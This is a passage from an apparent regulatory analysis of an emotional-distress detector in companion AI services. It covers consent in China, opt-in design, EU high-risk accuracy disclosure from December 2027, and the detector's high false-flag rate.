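| China, companion service | Probably not | Separate consent | Possibly, if the flag shows extreme mood swings |

If the detector stayed off until users turned it on after a clear explanation, most of these objections would no longer apply to personal accounts. In the EU, the company would still have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, which include declaring the system's accuracy. For the detector with an AUC of 0.64, the company would have to disclose that about four in five of its flags for milder distress were wrong.
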